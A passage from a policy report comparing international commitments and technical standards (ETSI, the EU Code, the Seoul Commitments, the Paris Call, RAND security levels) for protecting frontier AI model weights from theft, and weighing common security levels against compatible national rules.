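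The technical standards route has moved fastest. The UK published its code in January 2025, ETSI issued a technical specification in April, and the full European standard followed in December. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. No other text in the table has a procedure for withdrawing conflicting standards. In January, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the UK would soon update its code to match.

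A graded standard from a body like ETSI could reach companies through texts they have already accepted, since the Hiroshima Code, the Seoul Commitments and the EU Code all refer to international standards. ETSI also lists the Hiroshima Code among its references.

But the ETSI standard sets a minimum for AI systems of every kind. To make it graded, ETSI would have to add higher levels and a rule for which models need them. It would also have to replace "proportionate" with a requirement that an assessor can check. ETSI has a companion specification for assessing conformity, but an assessor applying the sentence on weights must first decide how much protection is proportionate.

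Government institutes that test advanced models could help set thresholds. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to launch an international network of these institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed there to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards. This was governments' most direct attempt to settle which capabilities should call for stronger protection. More than two years later, none of the texts in the table contains a threshold that the 27 nations have agreed on.

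If institutes in London and Tokyo ran the same test of a model's skill in biology and got comparable results, both governments could set the same security requirement for the same score. But the institutes evaluate models, so someone else would still have to check whether a data centre can protect the weights from theft.

According to the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories of the Paris Call promised common technical standards and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, in a public repository they would create. They also see value in aligning how they classify serious incidents, which would at least let governments count thefts of weights in the same way. None of this requires a particular level of security. But several national authorities could create such a requirement without a new treaty by recognising the same graded standard,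 because the developers who signed would then have promised to follow it.

Convergence could also happen without an agreement, through the influence of a large market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the security chapter of the EU Code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. Weight security is a good candidate for this. A company might offer different privacy settings in Europe and America, but it makes little sense to guard one copy of a model and leave an identical copy exposed elsewhere. The EU Code's register of copies also covers every device that stores the weights, wherever it is.

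### What stands in the way

The freedom governments have left themselves is a serious obstacle to convergence. The G7 allowed each jurisdiction to implement the Hiroshima Code in its own way, and the signatories of the Paris Call deferred to national authorities, so two countries could recognise very different security standards and both keep their promises. The British and European technical texts also let organisations that run AI systems choose controls according to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". As with the Hiroshima Code's trade-secret standard, a company choosing on this basis has little reason to consider losses to the public.

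Secrecy makes it difficult for countries to share a standard at the higher levels. RAND showed that a level can be defined publicly, but a tester can't judge whether a real system would stop a foreign intelligence service without knowing what that service can do. Governments keep such knowledge secret, often even from allies. The Seoul signatories agreed to share sensitive details with trusted actors, such as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. The American government might therefore learn about OpenAI's defences, and the Emirati government about G42's, without either being able to compare the two.

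Agreeing on a common standard is even more awkward at SL4 and SL5, the top of the scale, where the attackers are states. If the US and China agreed on a common SL5, each government would be helping to set a standard meant to protect the other country's companies from its own spies. Either might prefer the other's developers to remain a little vulnerable.

Several important parties also did not sign the Paris Call, including the US, China, Google and Meta. The US was among the 11 parties to the Seoul Declaration, a statement by leaders at the 2024 summit (reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, sees a potential tension in China between joining international safety work and the government's more immediate priority of economic growth.

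For companies, the gaps depend on the text:

| Developers | Seoul Commitments | EU Code, security chapter | Paris Call | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Google, IBM, xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent | No | No | No | Yes |

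Google's absence from the Paris Call matters fairly little for weight security, because Google has accepted the much more detailed EU chapter. Meta's absence matters more, because it has signed neither the Call nor the chapter. The Seoul Commitments are the only one of these texts signed by both American and Chinese developers. As of METR's 2025 count, the three Chinese signatories had not published the safety frameworks they promised.

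China's voluntary commitments may matter more than they appear to. According to Singer, a government ministry guides the industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments, and the alliance's earlier recommendations laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 commitments also led to binding rules, China could have a law on AI security before the US does. That law would be unlikely to cover model weights explicitly unless the drafters added them.

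A common security level is hard to apply to developers that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek, which has released leading models for anyone to download. Most of the texts exempt published weights in some way. The exemptions make sense, but they allow one country's release policy to undo another's security policy. If a Chinese or French developer publishes a model as dangerous as one that an American company secures at SL4, the American company's security no longer protects the public from much. A common level would therefore work only alongside some agreement about which models are too dangerous to publish.

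Open-weight developers also have reason to protect their weights before release. A thief who took the weights during training could use them before the developer had finished its safety tests or decided whether to publish. The Chinese commitments mention "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects but do not specifically mention the period before release.

Cost is an obstacle for small firms. When the UK government consulted on its code, respondents noted that the market might lack the skills to implement it, and the government wrote its guide partly to help small and medium-sized companies. A hypothetical strong security programme costing $20 million a year would take up 0.2% of annual sales at a company with sales of $10 billion, but 40% at one with sales of $50 million.

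This is a good argument against one high minimum for everybody, but a weak one against a graded standard. A shop with a customer service chatbot, one of the guide's examples, would stay at the lowest level or hold no weights at all. A small company with a dangerous model is a difficult case because it may be unable to afford the right level of security, but a thief could do as much damage with its weights as with a large company's.

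### Common levels or compatible national rules?

Among the developers, Google DeepMind most clearly supports common levels, since it wants the whole field to adopt the ones it recommends. Anthropic wants governments that regulate AI to harmonise their standards of evidence, which is closer to a common standard of proof than to common levels. The leaders of 20 countries who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 asked governments to coordinate common standards, though not specifically for model weights.

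The case for common security levels is strongest where one model has copies in several countries. Suppose a developer keeps copies in four data centres, each in a different country and each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is then about 4%. If weaker rules in one country raise the chance at that site to 10%, the total rises to about 13%. People in the other three countries then face about three times the risk, even though their own governments' rules have not changed. Common levels would also stop a company from moving its weights to wherever the rules are cheapest to follow.

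Others would rather keep national rules and make them compatible, or "interoperable", which the G7's wording in the Hiroshima Code allows. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* describes a discussion of the UK code in which participants wanted to align it with American and European technical work so that companies would avoid duplicated effort. Under such an arrangement, one country might accept an inspection that another had already carried out.

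National rules have practical advantages. Employment and privacy laws limit how far a company may investigate its staff, so the same background check might be routine in one country and illegal in another. Experts still disagree about SL4 and SL5, and a mistake in a common rule would affect every country that adopted it. Compatible national rules are also more politically realistic than a common one. An American government whose officials reject global governance of AI might still recognise a foreign inspection, but it would be unlikely to accept a security level set by an international body.

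Advocates of national rules may reject shared thresholds, but they still need shared definitions of attackers and shared testing methods if those rules are to be compatible. Before accepting a Japanese inspection, for example, Canadian officials would need to know which attackers the inspectors had in mind and how they tested the defences. They would learn almost nothing from a certificate stating that protection was "proportionate".

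Governments could compromise by sharing RAND's security levels (SLs) while each decides which models belong at which level. RAND likewise defined the levels without assigning models to them. An inspection at SL3 would then mean the same thing in Canada and Japan, and it would be obvious if one country required SL3 for a model that another placed at SL4.

Under the compromise, a company could still keep its weights in the country that required only SL3. Governments could reduce that risk by applying their rules to every copy of a model sold in their market, wherever the company stores it. They could also agree on thresholds for only the few most dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with biological weapons, which the 27 nations discussed at Seoul.
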